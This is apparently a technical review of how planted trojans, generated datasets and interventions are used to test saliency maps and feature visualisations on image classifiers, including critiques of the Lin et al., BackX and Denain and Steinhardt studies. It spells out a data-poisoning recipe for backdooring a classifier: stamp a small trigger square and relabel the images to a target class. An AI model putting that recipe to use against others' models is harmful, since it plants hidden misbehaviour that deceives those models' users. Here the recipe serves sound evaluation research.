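# Testing vision interpretability tools with planted trojans and synthetic features

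## Why a planted flaw makes an interpretability tool testable

Interpretability tools for image models are methods for finding out which parts or properties of a picture a model responds to. Engineers use them to debug models and to look for behaviour that an ordinary accuracy test misses. The tools themselves are harder to check, because nobody knows everything an ordinary model responds to, so there is no known right answer to compare with a tool's output. One way around this is for researchers to plant a flaw of their own choosing in a model, so that they know what the tool should find, and then see whether it finds it.

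### Image classifiers and the tools that explain them

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "goose". *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard account of how it works. The picture's pixel values pass through a stack of layers made of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function to produce a number called its activation. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known labels of the training images as closely as possible, without anyone specifying what the classifier should look for.

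An attribution method scores each pixel or region of a picture by its importance to the logit of a chosen class. A saliency map shows these scores as colours over the picture. Some attribution methods use the model's internals. The simplest of these computes the gradient, which is how much the logit would change for a tiny change in each pixel. Other methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. Occlusion, for example, covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes.

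Feature synthesis constructs a new input instead of scoring an existing one. Its best-known form, feature visualisation, starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation of a chosen neuron or output. The final image is meant to show what that neuron responds to in general, whereas a saliency map concerns the response to a single picture. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *Don't trust your eyes*. Other synthesis tools optimise a small patch that pushes the model's classification of any picture containing it towards a chosen class.

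Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that an attribution method can only reveal something about features in pictures the user already has. A synthesis tool could in principle find a feature that nobody thought to collect pictures of.

### The missing ground truth

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that detects cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. The cancer centre sees far more cancer and prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. The network could therefore reach high accuracy by detecting the timestamp. This would be attribute reliance, in which the output depends on a visual property that may be irrelevant to the task.

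Suppose a saliency map for this network highlights the lung. The map would look equally reassuring whether the network uses lung tissue, as the tool indicates, or actually uses the timestamp. An engineer who already suspected the timestamp could erase it and see whether the output changes, but would then hardly need the tool.

Researchers often use human expectation as a substitute for the right answer. In the pointing game, a saliency map scores well if it highlights the object that the label names. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a model that might recognise a baseball bat from the presence of a hitter and a glove. A correct map would then highlight the hitter and glove instead of the bat, and the pointing game would count it as a failure. The test therefore penalises a correct tool when the model relies on the wrong features,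 which is when the tool is most needed.

Visual appeal is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is accurate. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that some saliency maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. A map can therefore outline a bird clearly just because the bird has edges. Synthesised images can mislead too. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately rigged a network so that one unit responds to feathers in photographs, but feature visualisation of that unit produces a doughnut. Their example shows that a clear, recognisable visualisation can be unrelated to how the unit responds to real photographs.

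Researchers have tried several automatic checks as well, and each has a gap:

- Deletion tests remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the model's output changes. A picture with holes in it resembles nothing in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone, an objection that Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, repeat from earlier work. Zhou and colleagues add that if either of two features is enough for the label, removing one changes nothing, and the test wrongly declares it useless.
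- Retraining the model on the damaged pictures makes them familiar, but then the test concerns a different model from the one that the map was explaining.
- Randomisation tests, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced, compare the map for a trained model with the map for a copy whose weights are random. If the two match, the method seems insensitive to anything the model learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes even this inference, on the ground that two models can yield similar maps without any fault in the method. In any case a method that passes has only escaped rejection; nobody has confirmed that its maps are right.

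### Planting a trojan

A trojan is a planted association that makes a model output a chosen wrong label, the target class, when a certain feature, the trigger, is present. Gu and colleagues, who studied trojans as a security threat and call them backdoors, give the example of a road-sign classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a particular sticker is on it. The attacker wants the model to keep its normal accuracy on clean images, since a customer who checks it on held-out images would otherwise reject it. This property also makes trojans useful for testing interpretability tools, because the flaw is real and known to its maker but doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy figures.

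The usual method is data poisoning, which alters or relabels a small share of the training images. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, write the stamping step as

x' = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ

Here x is the original image, x' is the stamped image, Δ is the trigger pattern, and M is a mask with the same height and width as the image and a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The original image is unchanged where M is 0 and replaced by the pattern where M is 1. A value of 0.5 blends the two equally, like a half-transparent watermark.

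*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) contains about the simplest complete example. It runs as follows.

1. Choose at random 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training images that do not already belong to the target class.
2. Stamp a white square, 3 pixels by 3, in the bottom right corner of each. In the formula, M is 1 at those nine pixels and 0 everywhere else, and Δ is white at the nine pixels.
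3. Change the label of every stamped image to the target class, here class 0, whatever the picture shows.
4. Train the classifier on the whole set, stamped and unstamped images together.

The relabelling in step 3 is essential because stamping alone would only teach the model to tolerate white squares. After relabelling, the stamped images have little in common except the square and the label, so the model learns to associate the two. The experimenter then checks two things. Accuracy on unstamped test images should stay close to that of a clean model (a comparable model without the planted flaw), and stamped test images from other classes should be classified as the target class.

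The mask M also serves as the answer key. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a yellow square in the corner makes the model label any picture "tench", a kind of fish. M records which pixels the square occupies, so a program can score a saliency map for the "tench" output by comparing it with M, and no person has to judge whether the map looks sensible.

Besides patches, Casper and colleagues used visual styles applied to the whole picture and ordinary objects already present in the photograph as triggers. For the object triggers, they changed only the label. All their triggers are visible to people. Invisible triggers, which worry security researchers most, would not suit this test, because the tools exist to help people understand a model and a person could not recognise an invisible trigger even if the tool reconstructed it perfectly.

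### Three sources of ground truth

Planted triggers, generated datasets and interventions are the three ways to obtain a known right answer. Each supports different claims, and many tests combine them.

With a planted trigger, the experimenter knows what causes the output. Adding the yellow square to a picture of a harvester switches the label to "tench", and removing it switches the label back. But the cause may not coincide exactly with the mask. Yang and colleagues object that the test by Lin and colleagues doesn't ensure that the trigger alone changes the output. Their own design blends a semi-transparent trigger into many different pictures, so that during training the trigger is the only dependable clue to the target class. The model might also rely on just part of the square, such as its corners, in which case a map that marked only the corners would be correct but score badly for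 overlap with the mask. Casper and colleagues add that poisoning tends to create an unusually strong association, so success at finding trojans may overstate how well a tool finds the weaker flaws of ordinary training.

The maker of a generated dataset creates every image with a program and so knows which features exist, where they are and which of them suffice for the label. *FunnyBirds* (2023), for instance, consists of artificial birds with five known parts. Kim and colleagues use simpler images, which are small and black and may contain a letter (A or B), a large white box, a small white box or any combination of these. The three letter options (A, B or none), with or without each box, make twelve combinations. Under one of their labelling rules, an image gets label 1 only if both boxes are present, and the letter is irrelevant.

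Planting a feature in the training data does not guarantee that the trained model uses it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on generated images in which the intended ground truth included objects at both the centre and the edge. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training images while ignoring the objects in the centre. An attribution method that correctly gave those objects no importance would have scored worse for it. Zhou and colleagues found a similar fault in an earlier test that used pictures of dogs and birds, with each animal always shown against its own kind of background. The test treated the background as the right answer because a model could do well on the background alone, but Zhou and colleagues verified that a model trained on those pictures could also do well on the animal alone.

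One of the two remedies in this literature, used by Zhou and colleagues, is to make the other features unreliable so that a model needs the planted one. In a two-class problem, they keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so a model that uses only the original content of the images can expect an accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5, that is chance. They then add a watermark to the images that now carry the positive label, and any model that does clearly better than chance on a large test set must be using the watermark. The answer key has to include every place where a watermark could have been. For example, if positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative ones along the bottom, a model may classify an image as negative because its top edge is empty, and a map that highlights that edge is then correct.

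Zhang and colleagues go further by setting a network's weights by hand, without training, so that it counts pixels of certain colours. This leaves no doubt about what the network uses, but a hand-built network may not resemble a trained one. They therefore treat the exercise as a sanity check. Failure shows that a method is not reliable across models in general, but passing is little evidence that it is.

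In an intervention, the experimenter changes one thing in the input and measures how the output changes. Kim and colleagues verify their models this way, comparing images that differ in a single feature, such as the presence of the small box. This gives direct evidence about the model under test, which a dataset alone cannot. But someone must first think of the feature to change, and in the X-ray case nobody had. The altered picture must also remain a plausible input, or the measurement has the same problem as the deletion tests. And the effect of one change may depend on what else the picture contains, as with the two features where either one is enough. Trojans make part of this easier because the experimenter still has the picture from before the stamping and can restore the original pixels instead of leaving a hole.

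### Three tasks of rising difficulty

The easiest test of a tool is whether it can highlight a trigger in an image that contains it. Lin and colleagues use this test. They give the tool the trojaned model and an image stamped with the trigger, then score how well the highlighted region matches the stamp. Whoever supplies that image has already done most of the work of finding the trigger.

Telling a flawed model from a normal one is harder. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, give the tool ordinary test images and check whether its visualizations of the flawed model differ from those of a group of clean models by more than the clean models' visualizations differ from one another. They call this "counterauditing" because the flawed models test the auditor's tools. The tool only has to show that something is wrong. But the test images may not contain the feature that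 triggers the flaw, so the tool may have to detect it from how the model processes ordinary images.

The hardest task is to name an unseen trigger. In the version by Casper and colleagues, a synthesis tool works from the model without any image containing the trigger, and it must produce images that let a person recognise the trigger among several candidates. Attribution methods cannot be used here because they need an image containing the trigger to score. Casper and colleagues argue that the task requires predicting how the model will behave on features the user has not yet seen, which is close to the position of an engineer looking for an unknown bug. The engineer is somewhat worse off, since the synthesis tools in this test are told the target class.

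## Saliency maps tested on images stamped with a trigger

Any attribution method should be able to mark a trigger in an image that contains it. Lin and colleagues tested seven methods on this task in 2020, in what they believed was the first systematic study of its kind, and some of the maps were badly misleading. In the example of the yellow square, the saliency map for the unstamped picture correctly marks the harvester. When the square is added to the corner and the model outputs "tench", the map highlights the hay instead of the square, which would lead an engineer who trusted it to conclude that the model confuses hay with fish.

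### Thirty-six trojaned models and seven methods

Lin and colleagues used three networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, that were already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained each one further on batches in which a fixed share of the images carried a trigger and the target label.

Of the 36 models, 18 have one target class. Their trigger is a grey-scale square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, either always in the bottom right corner or at a random place in each picture. These models cover every combination of three networks, three trigger sizes and two kinds of placement. The other 18 have eight target classes each, with a different trigger for each class. These triggers are 20 pixels wide and differ in texture, colour or shape.

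Stamping the trigger on a picture produced the target label in 82 to 100 per cent of cases in the single-target models, and in at least 98 per cent for most of them. The models with eight targets were less reliable. In AlexNet with differently shaped triggers in the corner, the stamp worked only 36 per cent of the time. Accuracy on clean images also fell more than it should with a good trojan. VGG-16 stayed within about three points of its original 72 per cent in the single-target models, but AlexNet fell from 57 per cent to between 42 and 50. Lin and colleagues say that single-target trojans did not reduce accuracy significantly, which is a fair description of VGG-16 but understates the drop in AlexNet.

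Four of the seven attribution methods use gradients from inside the network, and the other three observe how its output changes when parts of the picture change:

- Backpropagation is the plain gradient method, which treats a large gradient as a sign of importance.
- Guided backpropagation does the same but sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the layers, which gives a cleaner picture.
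- Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where each unit covers a wide area of the picture. It combines that layer's feature maps, weighted by gradients, and enlarges the result to the size of the picture, so its maps are coarse.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the previous two maps together, which keeps only the regions that both of them highlight.
- Occlusion slides a covering window across the picture in fixed steps.
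- Feature ablation divides the picture into a fixed grid and changes one group of pixels at a time.
- LIME covers many different combinations of regions, records the output probability each time and fits a linear model to the results. The weight of a region in that linear model is its importance.

The last three are much slower because they run the network many times to produce each map. Feature ablation took more than 75 seconds to explain one VGG-16 prediction.

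### From a map to a score

To compare a saliency map with the trigger, Lin and colleagues first need a definite region. They run the Canny algorithm, a standard edge detector, on the map and draw the smallest rectangle that contains every edge it finds. They then use three measures to compare this detected box with the trigger.

The first is intersection over union, the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

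IOU = area(B ∩ B′) / area(B ∪ B′)

B is the box around the true trigger and B′ is the detected box. A perfect match scores 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. Suppose the trigger is 60 pixels square and the detected box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 40 × 60 = 2,400 pixels and together cover 3,600 + 3,600 − 2,400 = 4,800, so the score is 0.5. The same error in pixels lowers the score more for small triggers. A detected box that extends 5 pixels past the trigger on every side scores 0.73 for a 60-pixel square but only 0.44 for a 20-pixel one.

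To measure the recovering rate, the experimenters copy the original picture's pixels back into the detected box and run the model again. The rate is the share of these recovered images to which the model gives their true label. This is a kind of intervention, and it helps test whether the box covers the part of the trigger the model uses. Overlap with the whole trigger can't test this, since Lin and colleagues noticed that a trojaned model may not rely on all of it.

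The recovering difference counts the pixels that still differ from the original after this repair:

RD = ‖x − x̂‖₀ / ‖x‖₀

Here x is the original image, x̂ is the recovered image, and ‖·‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries. The experimenters average this ratio over the test images, and a low value means little of the trigger remains.

Neither of the two recovery measures penalises a box for being too big. The stamped picture and the original are identical outside the trigger, so copying original pixels there changes nothing. A box covering the whole picture would therefore restore it completely. It would get the best possible recovering difference and, for pictures that the model classifies correctly when clean, a perfect recovering rate. Only the overlap score would show that the method had not located the trigger.

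The overlap score can also mislead because it uses a single box around all the edges. Suppose a map marks a 20×20-pixel trigger exactly but also has a faint speck above and to the left, so that the box around both measures 120×120 pixels. The overlap is then 400 / 14,400, or about 0.03, although nearly everything the map highlights is trigger. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the box makes their approach unsuitable for images with several triggers, and propose object detectors as a replacement, but this example shows that the problem can arise with only one trigger. A low overlap may mean that the method highlighted the wrong place, that it marked too wide an area, or that one stray edge stretched the box.

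### High recovery with modest overlap

The study's abstract says that six of the seven methods fail to highlight the whole trigger and that only a "model-free approach", meaning LIME, can uncover all of it. Averaging the published scores over the 18 models in each group gives a more complicated result.

| Method | Overlap, one target | Recovering rate, one target | Overlap, eight targets | Recovering rate, eight targets |
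|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.97 |

LIME leads on recovery. It has the best recovering rate on 8 of the 18 single-target models (including one tie with backpropagation) and on 14 of the 18 eight-target models (including five ties with occlusion). Lin and colleagues' table shows it reaching 100 per cent on ten of the eight-target models and at least 75 per cent on the rest, though they write that it reaches 100 per cent on almost all of them.

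On overlap, though, LIME ranks in the middle for single-target models and second from last for the others, and it has the highest overlap on just 2 of the 36 models. The paper also says that LIME often matches the trigger region exactly, with an overlap of one, but the averages limit how often that can have happened. Overlap is never negative, so the share of images with an exact match can't exceed the average overlap. LIME's average never exceeds 0.57 on the single-target models. For triggers that differ in shape, it is between 0.13 and 0.18, so at most 18 per cent of those images could have had an exact match.

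LIME's overlap is probably low because its boxes usually contain the trigger and much else. Its recovering difference is lower than that of the other methods, which means that few trigger pixels fall outside the box, so the low overlap must come mainly from excess area. For example, if the overlap is 0.18 and a 20-by-20-pixel trigger lies wholly inside the detected box, the box covers about 2,200 pixels, the area of a square 47 pixels wide. That is good enough for someone who wants to disable the trigger by painting over it, but someone trying to learn what the trigger looks like would have to search an area more than five times its size.

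The claim that LIME uncovers the entire trigger is true in that its box tends to cover the trigger, but LIME doesn't separate the trigger from its surroundings. The version of the paper published in 2021 has a slightly more careful conclusion than the earlier text. It says that the other methods "often fail to identify trigger regions", rather than that they simply fail, and that LIME "is able to" reveal the whole region. The abstract kept the stronger wording.

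Grad-CAM shows the same pattern in one network, ResNet-50. With a 20-pixel square trigger in the corner, its overlap is only 0.16 but its recovering rate is 100 per cent, because its coarse map covers the whole trigger and much more. On VGG-16 and AlexNet, it tends to mark a small region inside the trigger, and repairing that region doesn't restore the label.

### Large triggers and fixed windows

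LIME's advantage also depends on the size of the trigger. On the single-target models, its average recovering rate falls from 94 per cent for 20-pixel squares to 84 per cent for 40-pixel squares and 67 per cent for 60-pixel squares. All eight of its best results on these models come from the two smaller sizes. For the largest squares, plain backpropagation, the oldest and simplest gradient method, averages 74 per cent, higher than LIME.

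Lin and colleagues conclude from the recovering difference that the methods in general are poor at detecting large triggers. That measure alone isn't enough to support the conclusion, because it rises with the size of the trigger even when a method misses the same proportion of it. Missing half of a 60-pixel square leaves 1,800 wrong pixels, while missing half of a 20-pixel square leaves 200, so the recovering difference would be about nine times higher for the larger square. LIME's falling recovering rate is better evidence, but the trend doesn't hold in every case. On AlexNet with randomly placed squares, backpropagation's overlap and recovering rate both improve as the square grows, reaching 0.74 and 98 per cent.

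Occlusion has the most striking failures. With 60-pixel squares at random places, its overlap is 0.10 on VGG-16, 0.11 on ResNet-50 and 0.23 on AlexNet. With squares of the same size in the corner, it is between 0.53 and 0.54 on all three. The recovering rate on VGG-16 drops from 45 per cent in the corner to 9 per cent at random places. The paper attributes this to the covering window moving in fixed steps, so that a trigger at an arbitrary position rarely lines up with it. Some of the good scores are consistent with this explanation too. For textured triggers in the corner, the overlap is 0.70 on all three networks, which suggests that it depends more on the window positions than on the models.

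However, misalignment doesn't explain why occlusion gets worse as a randomly placed square gets larger. Perhaps a window smaller than the trigger hides only part of it, and the part still visible is enough to keep the target label. The corner results suggest this isn't the whole explanation, since those squares are just as large. The study ran each method with its default settings and says that other settings might have given better results.

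Part of a trigger may be enough to produce the target label, which affects the recovering rate for every method. In one AlexNet example, the detected box matches a small trigger almost perfectly, yet after the repair the model still doesn't give the true label, because a sliver of trigger remains outside the box. On VGG-16, backpropagation tends to mark just the edges of a large square, and repairing the marked region often leaves the target label in place. Lin and colleagues infer that the marked region was not important enough. But if either the edges or the interior would suffice, the map may score badly even though it marked something the model uses. Deletion tests have the same problem when either of two features is enough for the label. A low recovering rate therefore doesn't show whether the method marked the wrong pixels or too few of them, though a high one does show that the box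 removed everything the model needed for the target label.

The small number of images is another reason to be cautious about the finer comparisons. The experimenters sampled 100 images and, according to the 2021 version by Lin and colleagues, used only those that the model classified correctly when clean and that the trigger then switched to the target class. With clean accuracy around 70 per cent, that leaves roughly 70 images even when the trojan works every time. For some models it may have left far fewer. On VGG-16 with shaped triggers at random places, the seven recovering rates are 0.75, 0.75, 1.00, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75. These are all multiples of a quarter, as they would be if only four images were usable. The corresponding rates for ResNet-50 are all multiples of a seventh, to two decimal places. If the numbers really were that small, the "best" method on these models beat the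 next one by a single image. The large effects, such as occlusion's sharp drop in performance on big, randomly placed squares, appear across several models and are much less likely to be due to chance.

### Whether the trigger alone changes the output

In May 2024 Yang and colleagues published BackX, a benchmark that still uses a trojan as ground truth but changes how the test works. They argue that in the 2020 design, something other than the trigger could cause the model's output. A saliency map that marked this other cause would be correct, but the test would count it as wrong.

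An opaque stamp adds the trigger but also hides whatever was underneath. A 60-pixel square covers about 7 per cent of the 224-by-224-pixel images that these networks usually take. The stamp may therefore remove some evidence for the true class while adding evidence for the target class. BackX reduces this loss by blending a semi-transparent trigger into the image, which leaves the original content partly visible.

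The criticism applies more to some of the 36 models than to others. Lin and colleagues compared each picture before and after stamping and kept only those where the stamp changed the label, so the stamp made the difference in every picture they scored. When a trojan works on 99 or 100 per cent of pictures, the background can't matter much. But on AlexNet with shaped triggers in the corner, the same stamps failed on almost two-thirds of the pictures, so their success must depend partly on what else is in the picture, and a map that highlighted some of the background might be accurate.

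Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, that a trojaned model often responds to patterns other than the planted one, which they call trigger generalisation. The mask then records only one of the patterns the model has learned to respond to. To fix this, they train the trojan to respond only to patterns very close to the planted one. BackX addresses a different problem by making the trigger the only dependable clue.

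BackX starts from four criteria for a faithful benchmark. The model being explained must stay the same during the test, which rules out retraining it on damaged images. The inputs must stay close to what the model saw in training, which rules out cutting holes in them. The benchmark must have a known right answer to check attributions against. The measure must be sensitive enough to detect differences between attributions.

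The 2020 test clearly meets the first criterion. It does fairly well on the second because it fills the detected box with real pixels, although the training data may not have included images with half a trigger. The criticism about the trigger applies to the third criterion. The test is weak on the fourth because it uses a single box, which can give nearly the same score to a widely scattered map and to an accurate one with a distant speck.

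### Restoring pixels in order of rank

BackX replaces the box with a repair of individual pixels. Yang and colleagues write it as

x̂ = x̃(1 − S) + xS

where x̃ is the image with the trigger, x is the original, and S is a mask that is 1 at the pixels the attribution method ranks highest and 0 elsewhere. This is the stamping formula run in reverse, with the original pixels returning where S is 1. Repeating the step with a larger and larger share of pixels shows how quickly a method's ranking leads to the trigger.

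This removes the advantage of marking too much. If two methods each restore 400 pixels, the one that uses more of them on the background has fewer left for the trigger. The distant speck also has little effect now. If it takes up 5 of the 400 pixels, the method loses only those 5, whereas previously the speck stretched the whole rectangle.

Three measures follow the repair:

- The attack success rate is the share of repaired images that the model still assigns to the target class. It should fall quickly if the method ranks the trigger's pixels first.
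- Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that the method has selected. If the trigger has 400 pixels and 300 of them are among those restored, recall is 0.75.
- The fractional logit change measures how far the repair has moved the model's raw score, in relative terms.

The change in the target class's logit can show a partial repair that leaves the predicted label unchanged. If restoring some pixels lowers the logit for "tench" from 12 to 9 and every other class is still below 9, the attack success rate stays the same even though the repair has had an effect. Recall depends only on the mask, so it would penalise a method for ignoring trigger pixels that the model also ignores. When recall is low but the logit still falls steeply, the model probably relies on only part of the trigger. The overlap score and recovering rate allowed a similar comparison in 2020, but the width of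 the box confounded that comparison.

Yang and colleagues also support the design with two propositions and claim a theoretical advantage over earlier benchmarks. The strength of this argument depends on how closely a real training run matches the conditions of the proof. A proof can establish that a model that learned the association as intended should respond to the trigger, but whether a particular ResNet learned it that way has to be measured, as the trained network in AttributionLab showed. The attack success rate before any repair is one part of that check, and the change after restoring the whole trigger is another.

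Restoring real pixels doesn't settle the wider dispute about testing by removal either. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, describe how to evaluate explanation methods properly as an open problem, and note that deletion tests and their variants are still the most common approach. Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, report that a test that accounts for the distribution of natural inputs gives significantly different results from earlier tests. If the choice of test can change the order of the methods that much, one benchmark's ranking is weak grounds for choosing a tool.

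### Signs, colours and the output being explained

In BackX, Yang and colleagues also identify two confounders that earlier comparisons often treated as technical details. One is how the experimenter processes the raw attributions before scoring them, and the other is which model output the attributions explain. Two research groups could get different scores for the same method on the same trojaned model because they made these choices differently.

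The most important processing choice is whether to keep the sign of an attribution or take its absolute value. The gradient at a pixel measures how the model's output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. In a black-and-white checkerboard trigger, brightening a white square would strengthen the pattern and brightening a black square would weaken it, so the white squares may have positive gradients and the black ones negative gradients. Ranking pixels by signed value would then put half of the trigger at the bottom of the list, even though both halves are equally necessary to the pattern, and trigger recall would stay at 0.5 until most of the image had been repaired. Taking absolute values brings both halves to the top.

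Taking absolute values can do harm with other methods. Some attribution methods take the change in output from a blank reference picture and divide it among the pixels, and a negative share means that the pixel counts against the class. For the "tench" output, the harvester's pixels might have large negative shares because they support "harvester" instead. Absolute values would then place the harvester near the top of the ranking, alongside the trigger. No single rule about signs is neutral between the two kinds of method, so a benchmark that imposes one may favour the methods it suits.

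Colour causes a smaller version of the same problem. A colour picture has red, green and blue values at every pixel, but a saliency map has only one number per pixel. Yellow is high in red and green and low in blue, so a model that detects a yellow square might have gradients of +2, +2 and −4 at a pixel in the square. These add up to 0, so the pixel doesn't show up on the map. Adding their absolute values instead gives 8.

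The second confounder is whether to explain the logit or the probability. The softmax probability of the target class t is

p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_j is the logit of class j. Its gradient with respect to an input pixel x_i is

∂p_t/∂x_i = p_t (∂z_t/∂x_i − Σ_j p_j ∂z_j/∂x_i)

The term after the minus sign is the average of the gradients of all the logits, weighted by the classes' probabilities. Subtracting it means that an explanation of the probability shows what raises the score for "tench" relative to the other classes, whereas an explanation of the logit shows what raises the score itself. With only two classes, "tench" and "harvester", the gradient of the probability reduces to p_t · p_h · (∂z_t/∂x_i − ∂z_h/∂x_i). A pixel that raises both logits equally gets zero attribution under this formula, even though it is important to the "tench" logit taken alone.

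A successful trojan also pushes the probability of the target class close to 1, where it hardly responds to changes in the logits. Suppose the "tench" logit is 7 above the "harvester" logit, which gives a probability of about 0.999. If covering part of the trigger cuts that lead by more than a quarter, to 5, the probability only falls to 0.993.

This might account for some of the 2020 results. The three methods in that study that alter the image, including occlusion, measure importance by changes in the output probability. A small window over a large trigger might lower the target logit substantially but barely change the probability, so the map would show almost nothing there. If so, occlusion scored poorly on large squares at random places partly because the experimenters chose to explain the probability rather than the logit. We can't tell from the published scores, because the study did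 not run the same methods on both.

BackX also can't confirm or refute what Lin and colleagues found about LIME and occlusion, because neither is among the nine attribution methods it compares. A direct check would repeat the 2020 test of occlusion on the logit, using windows of several widths, including one at least as large as the trigger. It would score the maps pixel by pixel instead of with a box.

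## Can visualisations tell a flawed model from a normal one?

The tests on stamped images require a picture containing the trigger. A customer who receives a model from a supplier usually has no such picture and may not know whether the model is flawed. Denain and Steinhardt's 2022 test is closer to the customer's situation because it compares a suspect model's visualisations with those of clean models. Several of its planted flaws aren't trojans.

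### Ten stark anomalies and fourteen subtle ones

All the models are ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Twelve are clean models that share the same training settings and differ only in their random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. Another 24 are anomalous in one of seven ways. Three of these ways usually lower accuracy on ordinary test images, and Denain and Steinhardt call them stark:

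- Randomised smoothing (three models) adds random noise to the training images. Even the weakest noise brings accuracy down to 40 per cent or less.
- Adversarial training (six models) alters each training image slightly, in a way calculated to mislead the model.
- Training on stylised pictures (one model) makes the network rely more on shape and less on texture. Its accuracy is 60 per cent.

Smoothing and adversarial training can usefully regularise a model, discouraging it from fitting accidental details of its data. Most of the models here are regularised so heavily that their accuracy suffers.

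The other four kinds are subtle, meaning that the model behaves differently only on certain unusual inputs:

- Six models have trojans. Their accuracy on clean images is at most one percentage point below normal.
- Four models have a spurious cue. The experimenters printed the number of the correct class in the bottom right corner of 10, 30, 50 or 100 per cent of the training images.
- Three models never saw any images of one class, which was backpack, academic gown or Welsh springer spaniel.
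- One model saw only blurred faces. Its overall accuracy falls by less than one point, but it does much worse on harmonicas, because the blur hides part of the evidence.

The division between subtle and stark models is slightly inconsistent. Printing the number on every training image greatly reduces the model's accuracy on ordinary images, yet this model counts as subtle. The weakest adversarial training counts as stark, even though its perturbations are 500 times smaller than the strongest of the same type.

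### From two pictures to an anomaly score

Three of the five visualisation methods also appeared in the 2020 study by Lin and colleagues: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM. The fourth, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a reference image x₀, which is often blank:

(x − x₀) · ∫₀¹ ∇f_c(x₀ + α(x − x₀)) dα

Here f_c is the logit of class c. As α goes from 0 to 1, the reference fades into the real image, and the method averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average by how much the pixel changed.

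The fifth method, caricatures, is a form of feature visualisation. It records a layer's activations for a given image and searches for a new image whose activations point as strongly as possible in the same direction. The result exaggerates whatever the layer responds to in the original. Denain and Steinhardt made caricatures for seven layers and averaged the scores.

To compare two visualisations, they use a distance called LPIPS. It feeds both pictures to a separate image network, in this case AlexNet, and measures how far apart the network's internal features are. Earlier research had found that this agrees well with people's judgements of how similar two photographs look. The anomaly score for one input image is then

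A = (average distance from the suspect's visualisation to the clean ones) / (average distance between the clean ones)

Suppose the clean models' saliency maps for a picture of a goose are 0.20 apart on average, and the suspect model's map is 0.26 away from them. The suspect's score is 0.26 / 0.20 = 1.3. If training with different seeds produced clean models whose maps were 0.26 apart, the same suspect would score 1.0 and look normal.

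For the detection test, the experimenters average the scores over 50 random ImageNet test images. A method detects a model if the model's average is higher than those of all twelve clean models. This threshold is fairly lenient, because a thirteenth clean model would have the highest average about one time in thirteen, so we should expect a false alarm rate of roughly 8 per cent.

### Which models the methods detected

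The table gives the number of models that each method detected.

| Anomaly (number of models) | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial training (6) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Stylised pictures (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trojan (6) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious cue (4) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
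| Missing class (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the five methods succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts on the stark models and 26 of 70 on the subtle ones. Visualisations are least needed for the stark models, since an ordinary accuracy test would usually flag them.

Some of the success on stark models may come from training differences unrelated to the anomaly. Denain and Steinhardt trained the subtle models themselves with the same settings as the clean ones, but took the stark models from other groups, some of whom had used different batch sizes or fewer passes through the data. These differences probably don't matter for heavy smoothing, where the visualisations look obviously different, but they could matter for the weakest adversarial training, which only integrated gradients and caricatures detected.

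Results on the subtle models differ a lot between methods. Caricatures detect every trojan but only one spurious cue, while integrated gradients do the reverse. Someone who used both would catch only 10 of the 14 and would get more false alarms. They would also have to know in advance to pick these two methods.

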